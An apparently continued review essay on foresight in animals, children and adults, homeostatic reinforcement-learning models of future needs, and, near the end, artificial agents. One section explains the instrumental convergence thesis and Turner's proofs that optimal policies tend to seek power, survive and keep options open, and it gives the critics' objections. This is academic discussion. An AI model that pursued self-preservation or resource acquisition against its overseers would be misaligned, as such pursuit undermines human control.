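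The children probably chose water for the future because they were thirsty, not because they were tired of pretzels. *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow* (Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Caitlin Mahy in which thirsty children went back to choosing pretzels for the future soon after drinking some water, even though they had eaten just as many pretzels as before. Mahy's result also weakens the explanation that children expected to get salty pretzels again the next day and sensibly asked for water to go with them, because they would have had the same reason to ask for water after a drink.

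Mazachowsky and colleagues report that children showed no improvement on this task between ages 3 and 13. This is hard to reconcile with Suddendorf and Corballis's account, which links the difficulty to a general problem with imagining a state of mind that conflicts with one's own, because children usually get much better at that around age 4. It also suggests that knowing about needs is not enough, since most 3-year-olds can choose what to pack for a trip to a waterfall, yet much older children who are thirsty choose water for tomorrow.

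Young children may also not understand how bodily states change. *Will I Want These Stickers Tomorrow?* (Martin-Ordas, 2017) mentions a study in which 4- and 5-year-olds could not work out that a story character who had eaten long ago would want food more than one who had just eaten. Martin-Ordas therefore tested 98 children of these ages with stickers and chocolates. Some first received a bag of whichever they liked better. They then chose what to put in a box for themselves and in a box for another child.

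Among the 5-year-olds who already had a bag, 71% gave the other child their own favourite when the boxes were for right now. When the boxes were for the next day, 87% gave away the reward they liked less. Martin-Ordas concludes that 5-year-olds, unlike 4-year-olds, can predict a future need that conflicts with a present one. This conclusion is shaky because 5-year-olds without a bag also became less generous. In that group, 38% gave away their favourite when the boxes were for right now, and at most 10% did when they were for the next day. Perhaps 5-year-olds care less about another child's wishes when those wishes concern tomorrow. Owning stickers also does not remove the wish for more the way a meal removes hunger.

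### Do adults do any better?

Adults make similar mistakes. Thom and Clayton cite a 1969 study by Nisbett and Kanouse as evidence that people who shop while hungry buy too much. Mazachowsky and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people imagined hikers stranded without food or water. Those who had just exercised hard mentioned the hikers' thirst more often than people who had not exercised yet, but mentioned the hikers' hunger no more often. Their own thirst had apparently affected how they imagined somebody else would feel.

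It is less clear whether adults fail the pretzel test. In a study by Kramer and colleagues, only 21% of 33 adults who had eaten pretzels chose pretzels for the next day, compared with 66% of 32 adults who had not eaten any. But the first group took the test in a laboratory and the second after a lecture, and assignment to the groups was not random. Mazachowsky and colleagues corrected this with 198 adults, all tested in the same laboratory. In their study, 20% of those who had eaten pretzels chose them, as did 21% of those who had not.

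With groups this size, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of eating pretzels runs from a drop of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 10. In the preschoolers, the drop was 75 points. The small effect does not prove that adults foresee their wants accurately, because most of these adults preferred water anyway, so thirst could not have lowered the share choosing pretzels by much. Some explained that they always drank a lot of water. The test needs a snack that adults would normally choose. Mazachowsky and colleagues also found that thirstier people in both groups were more likely to choose water, but this may only mean that people who like water drink it often and notice when they want some.

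These results don't refute the human half of the hypothesis, which requires only that people can act for an absent need, not that they always do or that they judge the need correctly. A hungry shopper who buys too much is still buying food for days when their appetite will be different. But the human results should change how researchers interpret failures in animals. Nobody concludes from the results of 11 thirsty children that humans lack foresight, so a rhesus monkey eating now and going thirsty later is weak evidence that monkeys lack it. If humans and other animals do differ here, part of the difference may be how strongly their present state distorts their choices.

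### Knowing that one will be hungry

Remembering an event from one's own life involves what Tulving called autonoetic, or self-knowing, consciousness. A person who recalls walking through the snow in Ottawa has a sense of having been there. Knowing that Canadian winters are cold involves only noetic consciousness, his term for the awareness of knowing a fact. Martin-Ordas and colleagues use these examples for memory, but the distinction also applies to the shopper, who can pre-experience the evening's hunger or just know that it will come.

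Suddendorf and Corballis build a classification of foresight on this difference. In the simplest kind, an animal has learned to respond to a signal that something is coming, such as a sound before food. With semantic prospection, it can use general knowledge about the world without a prompt from its surroundings. Episodic foresight adds the details of a particular event. A host needs only general knowledge to expect that guests will be hungry, but has to think about the particular dinner to plan who should sit next to whom.

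Even when people can talk, it is hard to tell from their behaviour whether they are imagining the future or predicting it from routine. Martin-Ordas and colleagues report that when researchers asked 3-year-olds for something they would do tomorrow, only about 30% gave an answer that their parents judged accurate. When the questions were about specific events such as breakfast, about 63% did. A child who has cereal every morning can predict tomorrow's breakfast without imagining it. Zentall makes the same point about the past, noting that someone who always has pizza on Mondays can know on Tuesday that they had it last night without remembering the meal.

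### People who cannot describe tomorrow

Amnesic patients provide the best evidence on whether foresight needs imagination. K.C. could explain stalagmites but could not recall any event from his life, and he had similar trouble imagining events in his future. Suddendorf and Corballis report that patients who cannot answer simple questions about what happened yesterday are equally unable to say what might happen tomorrow. Yet Martin-Ordas and colleagues describe an amnesic patient who could not describe any event in his own future but could say which medical breakthroughs to expect in the next ten years.

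Some of these patients can also make sensible choices about the future. In delay discounting tasks, people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The 2014 review by Martin-Ordas, Atance and Caza mentions a group of patients with episodic amnesia but normal general knowledge who succeeded at such a task, although they could not imagine themselves in future events.

This is strong evidence that some decisions about the future don't require mental time travel, but it doesn't show whether that is true of decisions about needs that are not felt now. Someone offered more money next month also wants money today, so the choice resembles the apes' choice between fruit now and fruit drink later. Researchers could test whether knowledge is also enough when the need is absent by giving amnesic patients the pretzel test, or by asking them straight after lunch to choose food for the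 evening. If the patients chose about as well as other people, imagining the future would not be necessary for that kind of foresight either.

It is also unclear what these patients have lost. Thom and Clayton note that the hippocampus, a brain structure often damaged in amnesia, is active when healthy people imagine a scene with no particular date. Some patients with hippocampal damage can imagine single objects but not coherent complex scenes. They may therefore have trouble imagining the future because they have trouble constructing any scene, whether past, future or fictional, and their grasp of time could still be normal.

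### How much of foresight is episodic?

Suddendorf and Corballis want researchers to rule out instinct, learned responses and semantic prospection before crediting an animal with mental time travel. Semantic prospection is particularly difficult to exclude. In Osvath and Osvath's study, apes chose an unfamiliar tube to suck up a drink, which counts against a simple habit. Martin-Ordas, Atance and Louw argue that the study also excluded semantic prospection, but the apes could have relied on general knowledge of what tubes are good for. That knowledge is semantic, and Suddendorf and Corballis describe semantic memory as what lets an animal transfer learning from one context to another.

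Musgrave and colleagues describe a view, which they trace to Tulving, that the ability to plan comes entirely from the episodic system. In a 2014 paper on great apes, Mathias Osvath and Gema Martin-Ordas disputed this, questioning whether episodic cognition is the most important process behind future-directed behaviour and whether there is a clear line at which such behaviour becomes "truly" future-oriented. All thinking happens in the present, after all, and most of it is for the sake of something later. The patients who can weigh delayed rewards support the first doubt. The second goes too far if it means giving up specific questions, such as whether an animal can act against its present appetite. That question is clear even if "future-oriented" is vague.

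In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack ask whether animals represent time at all. They propose that animals keep a single model of how the world is now and update it as things change. A jay's model might include a worm in a certain corner that stops counting as food after five days. The jay would then behave correctly without representing the day it hid the worm. The same idea could explain the breakfast experiment, since a bird can act on the fact that a room has no food without thinking about the next morning.

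Martin-Ordas reports that McCormack and Hoerl object to children's tool tests, as Roberts and Feeney did to the ape studies, because a child who picks the right key may know only that it is useful. In *Children's future-oriented cognition*, McCormack and Hoerl propose studying foresight as part of how children come to understand time. That would help explain why passing a tool test and answering questions about tomorrow need not go together. Their theory about animals is difficult to test, though, because a bird could also store "jays get kibble before that tray comes back" as a timeless fact, and so act for a future appetite without having any idea of the future.

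Zentall is more optimistic about animals. He accepts that autonoetic consciousness is hard to measure in a creature without language, so he relies on unexpected questions, such as whether a pigeon had just eaten. More than 71% of the time, pigeons could also report which side they had just pecked, although the side had been irrelevant to their task. He also proposes that episodic memory exists to make planning possible. However, he overstates the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis by taking it to imply that animals have no episodic memory and cannot make plans.

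The link between memory and planning may also be weaker than Zentall suggests. In *Why might animals remember?*, Boyle and Brown (2024) point out that episodic memory might have several functions, which might differ between species. It could help a jay find its food or help an animal learn from a single event, whether or not it also helps the animal imagine the future. They therefore warn against concluding that an animal has no episodic memory because it fails at one thing humans use that memory for.

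### Elephants at a forked tube

Besides anticipating needs, foresight includes preparing for two possible outcomes when only one can happen. In a test by Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf, an experimenter dropped a reward into a forked tube, and it could fall out of either opening. Four-year-olds immediately and consistently put a hand under each. Two-year-olds and great apes covered only one opening, although later studies with apes and other primates have had mixed results.

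Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, gave 12 elephants in Thailand a similar tube, for about 180 trials alone and 180 with a partner. An elephant could cover both openings by putting the tip of its trunk under one and bending the rest under the other. Eight elephants did this at least once, but only Nammei did it at all regularly, starting after 205 trials. She then covered both openings in 46% of her trials alone and got the food in 61.5%, compared with the 50% she would have got by always guarding the same opening.

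Hope and colleagues had expected an elephant with insight to find the solution within a few trials, so Nammei's late discovery looks more like trial and error. The other elephants' failure is harder to interpret, because bending a trunk under two openings is more awkward than using two hands, and guarding a single opening gets the food fairly often with little effort. Pairs of elephants got the food in 60% of trials, but two elephants each guarding one opening will sometimes cover both without either considering both outcomes.

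Every elephant wanted the food when it chose where to put its trunk, and the food fell seconds later, so the task did not involve an absent need. The children's results suggest that preparing for two possible outcomes and planning for an absent need are separate abilities. Four-year-olds prepare for both openings at once, but in the pretzel experiment, seven of the eight thirsty 4- and 5-year-olds asked about the next day chose water. Planning a sequence is a further problem. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, found that both children and adults struggled to pick out in advance the two tools they would need.

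### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Thom and Clayton explain why acting for an absent need was taken as a sign of mental time travel. If an animal pre-experiences a future situation, the drives it would have in that situation can influence what it does now. A shopper who has just eaten, for example, might vividly imagine the evening, feel a trace of the hunger to come, and buy supper because of it. This is plausible, but simply knowing that they will be hungry later could also lead the shopper to buy supper. Acting for an absent need therefore does not by itself show mental time travel, although no experiment has yet shown an amnesic patient doing so by knowledge alone.

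Imagining the future doesn't require planning for a need that isn't felt now, since a hungry person can picture dinner. The same may be true of apes. *Affective forecasting in an orangutan* reports that one orangutan, like the human participants, could predict how juice mixtures it had never tasted would taste, for instance that sweetening lemon juice would improve it. If the orangutan really imagined the taste, it could do so while wanting the juice. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a single animal.

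Thom and Clayton also mention recordings from rats' brains in which hippocampal activity corresponded to routes the animals were about to take. Some researchers interpret this as a simple form of thinking about the future. Rats also went on eating the larger helping, which left them thirsty for longer. If both interpretations are right, a rat can look ahead along its route to a goal it wants now but cannot provide for a thirst it does not yet feel, a combination the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis allows.

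## How could an agent value what it will need rather than what it wants now?

Suppose an agent is about to walk to a place with no water. It isn't thirsty now, but it will be when it arrives. Should it carry a bottle? People find this decision easy, but writing it as an equation shows what an agent has to work out, and which experiments could reveal that an animal is working this out.

### Reward as relief

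Lind's simulated ravens gave food the same value whether or not they had just eaten. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the value of an outcome from the state of the body instead. They start from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as its temperature and water content close to ideal levels, or set points. They define drive as the distance between the body's state and its set point:

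*D*(*H*ₜ) = ( Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ,ₜ|ⁿ )^(1/*m*)

*H*ₜ is the body's state at time *t*, *h*ᵢ,ₜ is the level of variable *i* at that time, and *h*ᵢ* is its set point. The sum runs over all the variables the body regulates. The constants *m* and *n* determine how quickly drive grows with distance. If *n* is larger than *m* and both are above 1, the same drink is worth more to a thirstier animal. For example, with one variable, *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, drive is the square of the shortfall, so a unit of water is worth 19 to an animal ten units short and 3 to an animal two units short.

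Reward is the drop in drive that an outcome produces:

*r*(*H*ₜ, *K*ₜ) = *D*(*H*ₜ) − *D*(*H*ₜ + *K*ₜ)

*K*ₜ is the change the outcome makes to the body's state. A drink rewards a thirsty animal because it brings the body closer to its set point. If the animal has already had enough, the same drink pushes the body past the set point, and the reward is negative.

These formulas can apply to the body's current or future state, and the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is about which of the two an animal can use.

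### Three agents and a bottle

The numbers in this example are invented. The agent has a single variable, water, with a set point of 100. For simplicity, *m* = *n*, so its drive is its distance from 100. It leaves with 100 units and arrives two hours later with 60. The bottle holds 30 units, and carrying it reduces reward by 2 units. Each hour of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, so relief on arrival counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its full value. Leaving the bottle behind has a value of 0.

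One agent, the repeater, does whatever was rewarded before. It has learned from carrying other things that carrying lowers the score by 2, but it has never benefited from taking water. It therefore gives taking the bottle a score of −2 and leaves the bottle behind.

The present-valuer foresees that it could drink at the other end, but values the drink by its present drive. With 100 units in its body, 30 more would take it 30 past its set point. The drink is therefore worth 0.81 × −30 = −24.3, and the bottle −26.3. Even if the agent could leave the water undrunk, it would lose 2 and gain nothing. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, every animal except humans is limited in this way.

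The forecaster predicts its own state on arrival and values the drink by that:

value = γᵀ × [*D*(*Ĥ*ᴛ) − *D*(*Ĥ*ᴛ + *K*)] − *c*

*Ĥ*ᴛ is the state the agent predicts for *T* hours from now, γ is the share of value a reward keeps per hour of delay, and *c* is the penalty for carrying the bottle. The drink would reduce the agent's drive from 40 to 10, so the bottle is worth 0.81 × 30 − 2 = 22.3. The present-valuer uses the same formula with its current state in place of *Ĥ*ᴛ.

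Now suppose somebody packs the bottle for each agent on a few trips. After each trip, the repeater moves its score halfway towards the 22.3 it got.

| Agent | Value of the bottle on the first trip | After one trip with it | After five trips with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | −2 (leaves it) | 10.2 (takes it) | 21.5 (takes it) |
| Present-valuer | −26.3 (leaves it) | −26.3 (leaves it) | −26.3 (leaves it) |
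| Forecaster | 22.3 (takes it) | 22.3 (takes it) | 22.3 (takes it) |

The repeater's score approaches the number the forecaster calculated before setting out. After a few trips, only a change that puts them in a new situation, like the wrecked box proposed for the ravens, could distinguish them. If the route became cool and shady, only a forecaster that knew this would leave the bottle behind at once.

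A repeater could still get the first choice right by accident. If earlier trips without water had been unpleasant, the agent might have given setting off empty-handed a low score, and might then try anything else. But it would be as likely to pick up an empty bottle as a full one, so experimenters should offer both.

### How a little thirst can spoil the test

Suppose the present-valuer sets out with 97 units instead of 100. It now wants three units of water, which are worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 to it. This slightly outweighs the burden of carrying the bottle, so it takes the bottle, although its present thirst is less than a tenth of what it will feel on arrival.

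The test is more robust when the agent has to give up more to prepare for a future need. If carrying the bottle had a penalty of 10, an agent that valued it by present need would take it only when more than 12 units short, while an agent that forecast its need would take it even when completely full. This is a reason to give more weight to the squirrel monkeys, which gave up three dates, than to the chimpanzees that chose one sleeping tree over another at little extra effort.

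### Why the forecaster has to be a little impatient

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time. Suppose that its drive starts at *D*₀ and passes through *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on until it reaches zero. The discounted rewards add up to

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + … = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

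The agent can't change *D*₀, so the only way to increase the total is to reduce the discounted sum of its later drives.

If γ is 1, the agent doesn't discount, so the second term disappears and the route no longer matters. Suppose the agent eventually goes home, where there is plenty of water. Without the bottle, its drive rises by 40 and later falls by 40, so its rewards sum to zero. With the bottle, its drive rises by 40, falls by 30 at the dry place and falls by the last 10 at home, which also sums to zero. An agent that forecast its needs but didn't discount would therefore avoid the effort of carrying water and stay thirsty until it got home.

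With the 10% discount, relief at the dry place is worth more than the same relief at home ten hours later. The difference is 30 × (0.9² − 0.9¹²), or about 15.8, so the forecaster still takes the bottle. This is a quirk of counting only changes in drive and not the time spent thirsty. Anyone who builds a forecaster this way has to choose the discount carefully, because too steep a discount would also make it leave the bottle.

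### Anticipation learned by repetition

Animals prepare for some bodily needs in advance. Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1980 experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. The drop in temperature was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to start warming up before the alcohol could cool them.

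Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with 500 simulated agents that could respond to the signal by warming up or do nothing. Warming up kept the agents closer to the set point, so they gradually learned to do it. These agents are repeaters, because they prepare for a future need only after experiencing the results of both preparing and not preparing. The theory also predicts that animals could learn voluntary actions in the same way, such as pressing a lever for warmth on hearing a signal that predicts cold. An animal that did so would be acting for a need it did not yet have, but after enough training this would not show that it foresaw the need.

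Keramati and Gutkin also describe an agent that predicts what each action will bring and values it by the agent's current internal state. This works well when a key press delivers water within seconds, since the body hardly changes in that time. But such an agent would also value the bottle by its current state, rather than by what it will need later.

### Rats that have to taste the food first

An agent can value a future drink correctly only if it knows what the drink is worth in a state it is not in now. Rats often have to learn this by tasting the drink in that state, the process introduced earlier as incentive learning.

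In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) let 32 rats taste a flavoured sweet or starchy drink. Half tasted it while thirsty and half after drinking as much water as they wanted. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Finally, the experimenters tested half of each group while thirsty and half while sated, with the lever delivering nothing.

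| State when they first tasted the drink | State in the test | Presses compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Sated rats that had only had the drink while thirsty pressed the lever as if they were still thirsty. Among the sated rats, only those that had already tried the drink while sated pressed less (p < 0.02 against the other three groups together, using the raw number of presses). When the lever delivered the drink again, both sated groups pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to their pressing in training, so the drink was worth less to both sated groups.

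In another experiment, 36 rats pressed a lever for one drink and pulled a chain for another. They had tasted one drink when they were thirsty and the other when they were not. When tested while not thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that had earned the drink they had tasted in that state. They therefore knew which action earned which drink, and lacked only the value of the other drink when they were not thirsty.

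Lopez and colleagues report that when Dickinson and Dawson shifted rats from hunger to thirst, the rats favoured the action that earned sugar water only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, a 2022 review, similarly reports that rats trained while well fed do not immediately work harder when they become hungry.

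### A disgusting taste that became attractive at once

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found what looks like the opposite. Whenever a metal lever slid out of the wall, 12 rats got a squirt in the mouth of a solution about three times as salty as seawater. They learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing.

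After at least 50 of these pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day, the first time the lever appeared without the salt, the rats approached it, then sniffed and nibbled it. They had always found such strong salt disgusting, and as far as the experimenters knew they had never lacked salt before. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

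A stored score cannot explain this, because the lever's score could only have been negative. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue that the lever must have reminded the rats of the saltiness itself, separately from how unpleasant it had been. The rats' brains then combined this with the current state of their bodies to produce a new value.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model that adds the logarithm of a factor κ to the cue's learned value. In the rat's normal state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the lever keeps its negative value. If the learned value were −3 and salt hunger raised κ to 100, the new value would be about −3 + 4.6 = 1.6. Keramati and Gutkin object that models of this kind cannot explain how animals prepare for a need before it arises. When the warning signal comes, the body is still in its normal state,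 so nothing changes the value of preparing.

### Why the two results may not conflict

Unlike the rats in the incentive-learning experiments, the salt-hungry rats seemed to know the value of something they had never enjoyed. In *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, an essay updated in January 2026, Steven Byrnes suggests that timing may be the main difference. The salt arrived the instant the metal lever withdrew, whereas a rat in the incentive-learning experiments had to press a lever, walk to the food tray and open a flap to get the food.

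Balleine's results support this. As in the earlier experiment where rats had to do two things in order, a full stomach mainly affected the step nearest the food. The rats kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Byrnes retells a human example from Dickinson, who ate watermelon in Sicily and was later sick from too much wine. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls.

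Robinson and Berridge emphasise a different contrast, between being drawn to a cue and choosing an action for its result. In an experiment that Byrnes describes, rats were kept in a cage with one door to salt water and another to plain water. Some rats learned that pressing a lever opened the door to salt water, while others learned that it opened the door to plain water. When the experimenters made them crave salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Rats that had come across salt water more often in the cage also pressed more. The craving seems to have made the rats generally more active in a place they associated with salt, without making them choose the action that had led to it. Timing could also explain this, since the salt water was always some steps away from the lever.

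Past experience may also partly explain the salt result. Byrnes points out that the rats could have been slightly short of salt at some time in their lives, and that their ordinary food probably tasted a little salty.

### From a changed state to a predicted one

In both lines of research, the experimenters changed the rats' state before testing them, so the rats were already sated or already craving salt during the test. Even a perfect performance would therefore show only that a rat can value an outcome according to the rat's present state, as the present-valuer does. To act as a forecaster, a rat would have to avoid the salt lever today and still secure salt for tomorrow.

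Incentive learning suggests one way an animal could value what it will need later. An animal that has drunk from a bottle both when thirsty and when sated may have stored a value for each state, and could then use the value for the state it expects instead of the state it is in. These experiments don't show that rats can do this. But if animals learn values this way, a fair test of foresight has to let the animal drink from the bottle while thirsty beforehand. Otherwise it might foresee its thirst and still not know how valuable the bottle would be. Experimenters could provide this experience somewhere else, without ever letting the animal carry the bottle to the dry place.

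The salt rats didn't need this experience, but the new value they assigned seems to have depended on their craving. If so, a rat could use the same system to plan only by simulating a craving it did not have.

Salt would make a good test because an animal with enough of it finds a strong salt solution repulsive. Experimenters could use an odour each evening to signal whether a rat would crave salt the next day, and let it taste the solution in both states. On ordinary days, the rat could learn that the lever it presses in the evening determines which of two flavoured drinks it gets in the morning. One of the levers would then offer salt for the first time. A rat that anticipates its needs should choose salt after the odour that predicts a craving and avoid it after the other odour. The experimenters would also have to check that the rat refuses salt offered that evening, because the odour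 might bring on the craving early, much as the alcohol signal warmed the animals in advance. Rats may be too impatient to pass this test, but present appetite would be a poor explanation if they did.

### Recent models of future needs

Recent models contain parts of the forecaster, though some prepare for the future in simpler ways. In their review of the theory, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) write that most earlier studies used agents that learned without an explicit model of their bodies or surroundings. They propose a "partially model-based" agent that knows how its internal state changes, as people know when they will be hungry, but does not know how the outside world works or where to find food. Such an agent could predict that it will have 60 units of water left after two hours. To understand why the bottle would be useful, it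 would also have to know that there is no water where it is going.

An agent could also change its set point. In *[Social] Allostasis* (2025), simulated animals have needs for energy and company, and signals modelled on the hormones cortisol and oxytocin shift their set points according to their surroundings. Suppose the prospect of a dry journey raised the present-valuer's set point from 100 to 130. It would immediately be 30 units short, so the bottle would be worth 22.3 to it, the same as to the forecaster. Offering both agents a bowl of water at the moment of choice would tell them apart, because the present-valuer would drink it before leaving, while the forecaster would refuse it and take the bottle.

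Real hunger may work partly like this. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, a 2025 study, identifies brain cells that signal to "hunger" neurons when food unexpectedly becomes available or when desired food is unavailable. These signals let the hunger neurons predict changes in the body's energy balance, so present hunger may already include a forecast. That would weaken the distinction between present and future needs that the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis relies on. But an animal responding to such a forecast would still feel hungry now, unlike the shopper after lunch.

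*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) claims more broadly that the brains of advanced animals predict future needs and prepare for them. The alcohol experiment supports this for body temperature, but learning through repetition is enough to explain that result.

*The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, from November 2026, presents the model closest to the forecaster. An agent's present value state depends on its current deficits, and a second, prospective value depends on how much it predicts that a possible course of action will reduce them. If its prediction includes new deficits that develop along the way, the agent will foresee its thirst and take the water bottle. If it counts only the deficits it has when it sets out, a sated agent has nothing to reduce and will leave the bottle behind.

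## Do artificial agents take steps now for goals that lie later?

Most artificial agents never get hungry. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and engineers usually fix the reward for each outcome before training starts. A chess program, for example, gets the same reward for a win after a hundred wins as after none. Such an agent has no equivalent of the shopper's large lunch unless its designers give it a simulated body like those described earlier.

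The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis therefore has little relevance to most artificial agents. They resemble the chimpanzee Julia, who wanted the food in the last box throughout. But the animal research also asks how an agent comes to prepare, and that question does apply to them. An agent that picks up a key long before it reaches a locked door may have worked out where the key will be useful, or it may have acquired a habit of picking up keys during training.

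### How far ahead reward counts

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise the discounted sum of an agent's rewards:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward *t* steps from now, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards count from the start, but they count for less with each step of delay. In an invented example, picking up a key has a penalty of 1, and the key earns a reward of 10 when it opens a chest *T* steps later. Picking it up is worthwhile only if 10γᵀ is greater than 1.

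| Discount factor | Value kept after 10 steps | Value kept after 100 steps | Longest wait for which the key is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | practically none | 3 steps |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 229 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 2,301 steps |

This kind of discounting differs from the hyperbolic curve that psychologists use for animals. With *k* at 1 per minute, an animal that follows that curve prefers one piece of food now to two pieces in three minutes (1 against 0.5). Ten minutes earlier, it would have preferred the two pieces (0.14 against 0.09). A constant discount factor never produces such a reversal, because ten extra minutes of waiting shrink both values by the same proportion.

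A high discount factor makes preparation worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will discover how to prepare. It also doesn't determine whether a successful agent looks ahead or relies on stored values, since both methods can maximise the same sum of discounted rewards.

### Why very different goals can favour the same means

Some means, such as money, are useful for almost any goal, whether collecting stamps or curing a disease. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent machines would converge on such means whatever they ultimately wanted, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, both expect such agents to try to survive, keep their present desires, improve themselves and acquire resources. Philosophers call this claim the instrumental convergence thesis.

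Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of part of this idea. They considered all the ways of assigning rewards to the states of an environment and asked which first move is optimal for most of them.

A simplified version of their example has four places. If the agent goes left, it enters a room and stays there for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor, then chooses one of two rooms to stay in. Each place gives a reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. On average, the room on the left gives 1/2 and the better of the two rooms on the right gives 2/3. Turner and colleagues define the "power" of a position roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

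In this example, the chance that going right is optimal is

P(right) = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

If γ is 0, the agent compares only the left room with the corridor, and each is equally likely to give more reward. As γ approaches 1, the corridor hardly matters, and going right is optimal two times in three. With nine rooms on the right and γ at 0.99, going right would be optimal about 90% of the time. So the more an agent values later reward, the more reason it has to keep its options open.

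The general proof takes any assignment of rewards, random or not, and shuffles which place gets which reward. If the three rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six arrangements, and the best room is on the right in four of them. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost is about to catch the player, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including ones very different from the game's own score, because a living player can still reach many more outcomes.

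### What the critics dispute

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, but trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. The results are also limited because designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it may still be hard to specify a reward function that avoids the problem.

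Gallow's main objection is that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people reach their goals, yet few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal was to deliver milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to gather resources.

Gallow imagines an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires to see what remains of the thesis. If this agent faces a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. When it has more options or makes several choices in a row, it is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, keeping its present desires, and choices that allow more choices later.

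The last bias agrees with the example of the rooms. In Gallow's version, an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and taking a prize ends the game. With five prizes and random desires, the first prize is the favourite only one time in five, so the agent will probably wait. But the same bias towards having more choices later can lead an agent to risk its life. In another of Gallow's games, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

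Both results depend on counting outcomes, and so on what counts as a separate outcome. If the left room had two corners and the agent could care which one it stood in, going left would be as good a bet as going right. An argument about real agents needs to explain why one way of dividing the world into outcomes is the relevant one. It also needs some idea of which goals training tends to produce, since they are unlikely to be random. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments require an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

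*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that agents will protect their present goals. It argues that rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. The shopper from the start doesn't try to keep their present desires. They expect their desires to change by evening and buy food for the ones they will have then.

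### The same behaviour from a habit

The instrumental convergence thesis is about which actions would serve an agent's goals, so even if it were correct, it would not explain how an agent comes to choose those actions. The experiments with jays and apes show why this matters, because an animal that acquires something early may be planning, following an instinct or repeating what got it food before.

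An artificial agent could learn to hoard coins because coins regularly preceded reward in training, just as Lind's simulated ravens learned to prefer a stone to food. Devaluation could reveal this, as it does in rats. If the shop that takes the coins closed, only an agent that looked ahead would stop collecting them as soon as it learned of the closure. Researchers can also look for the plan inside an artificial agent's network and try to alter it.

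### Finding a plan inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning. Its designers did not give it a model of the game or a procedure for searching through moves.

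Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better when given the network's activity than when given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information.

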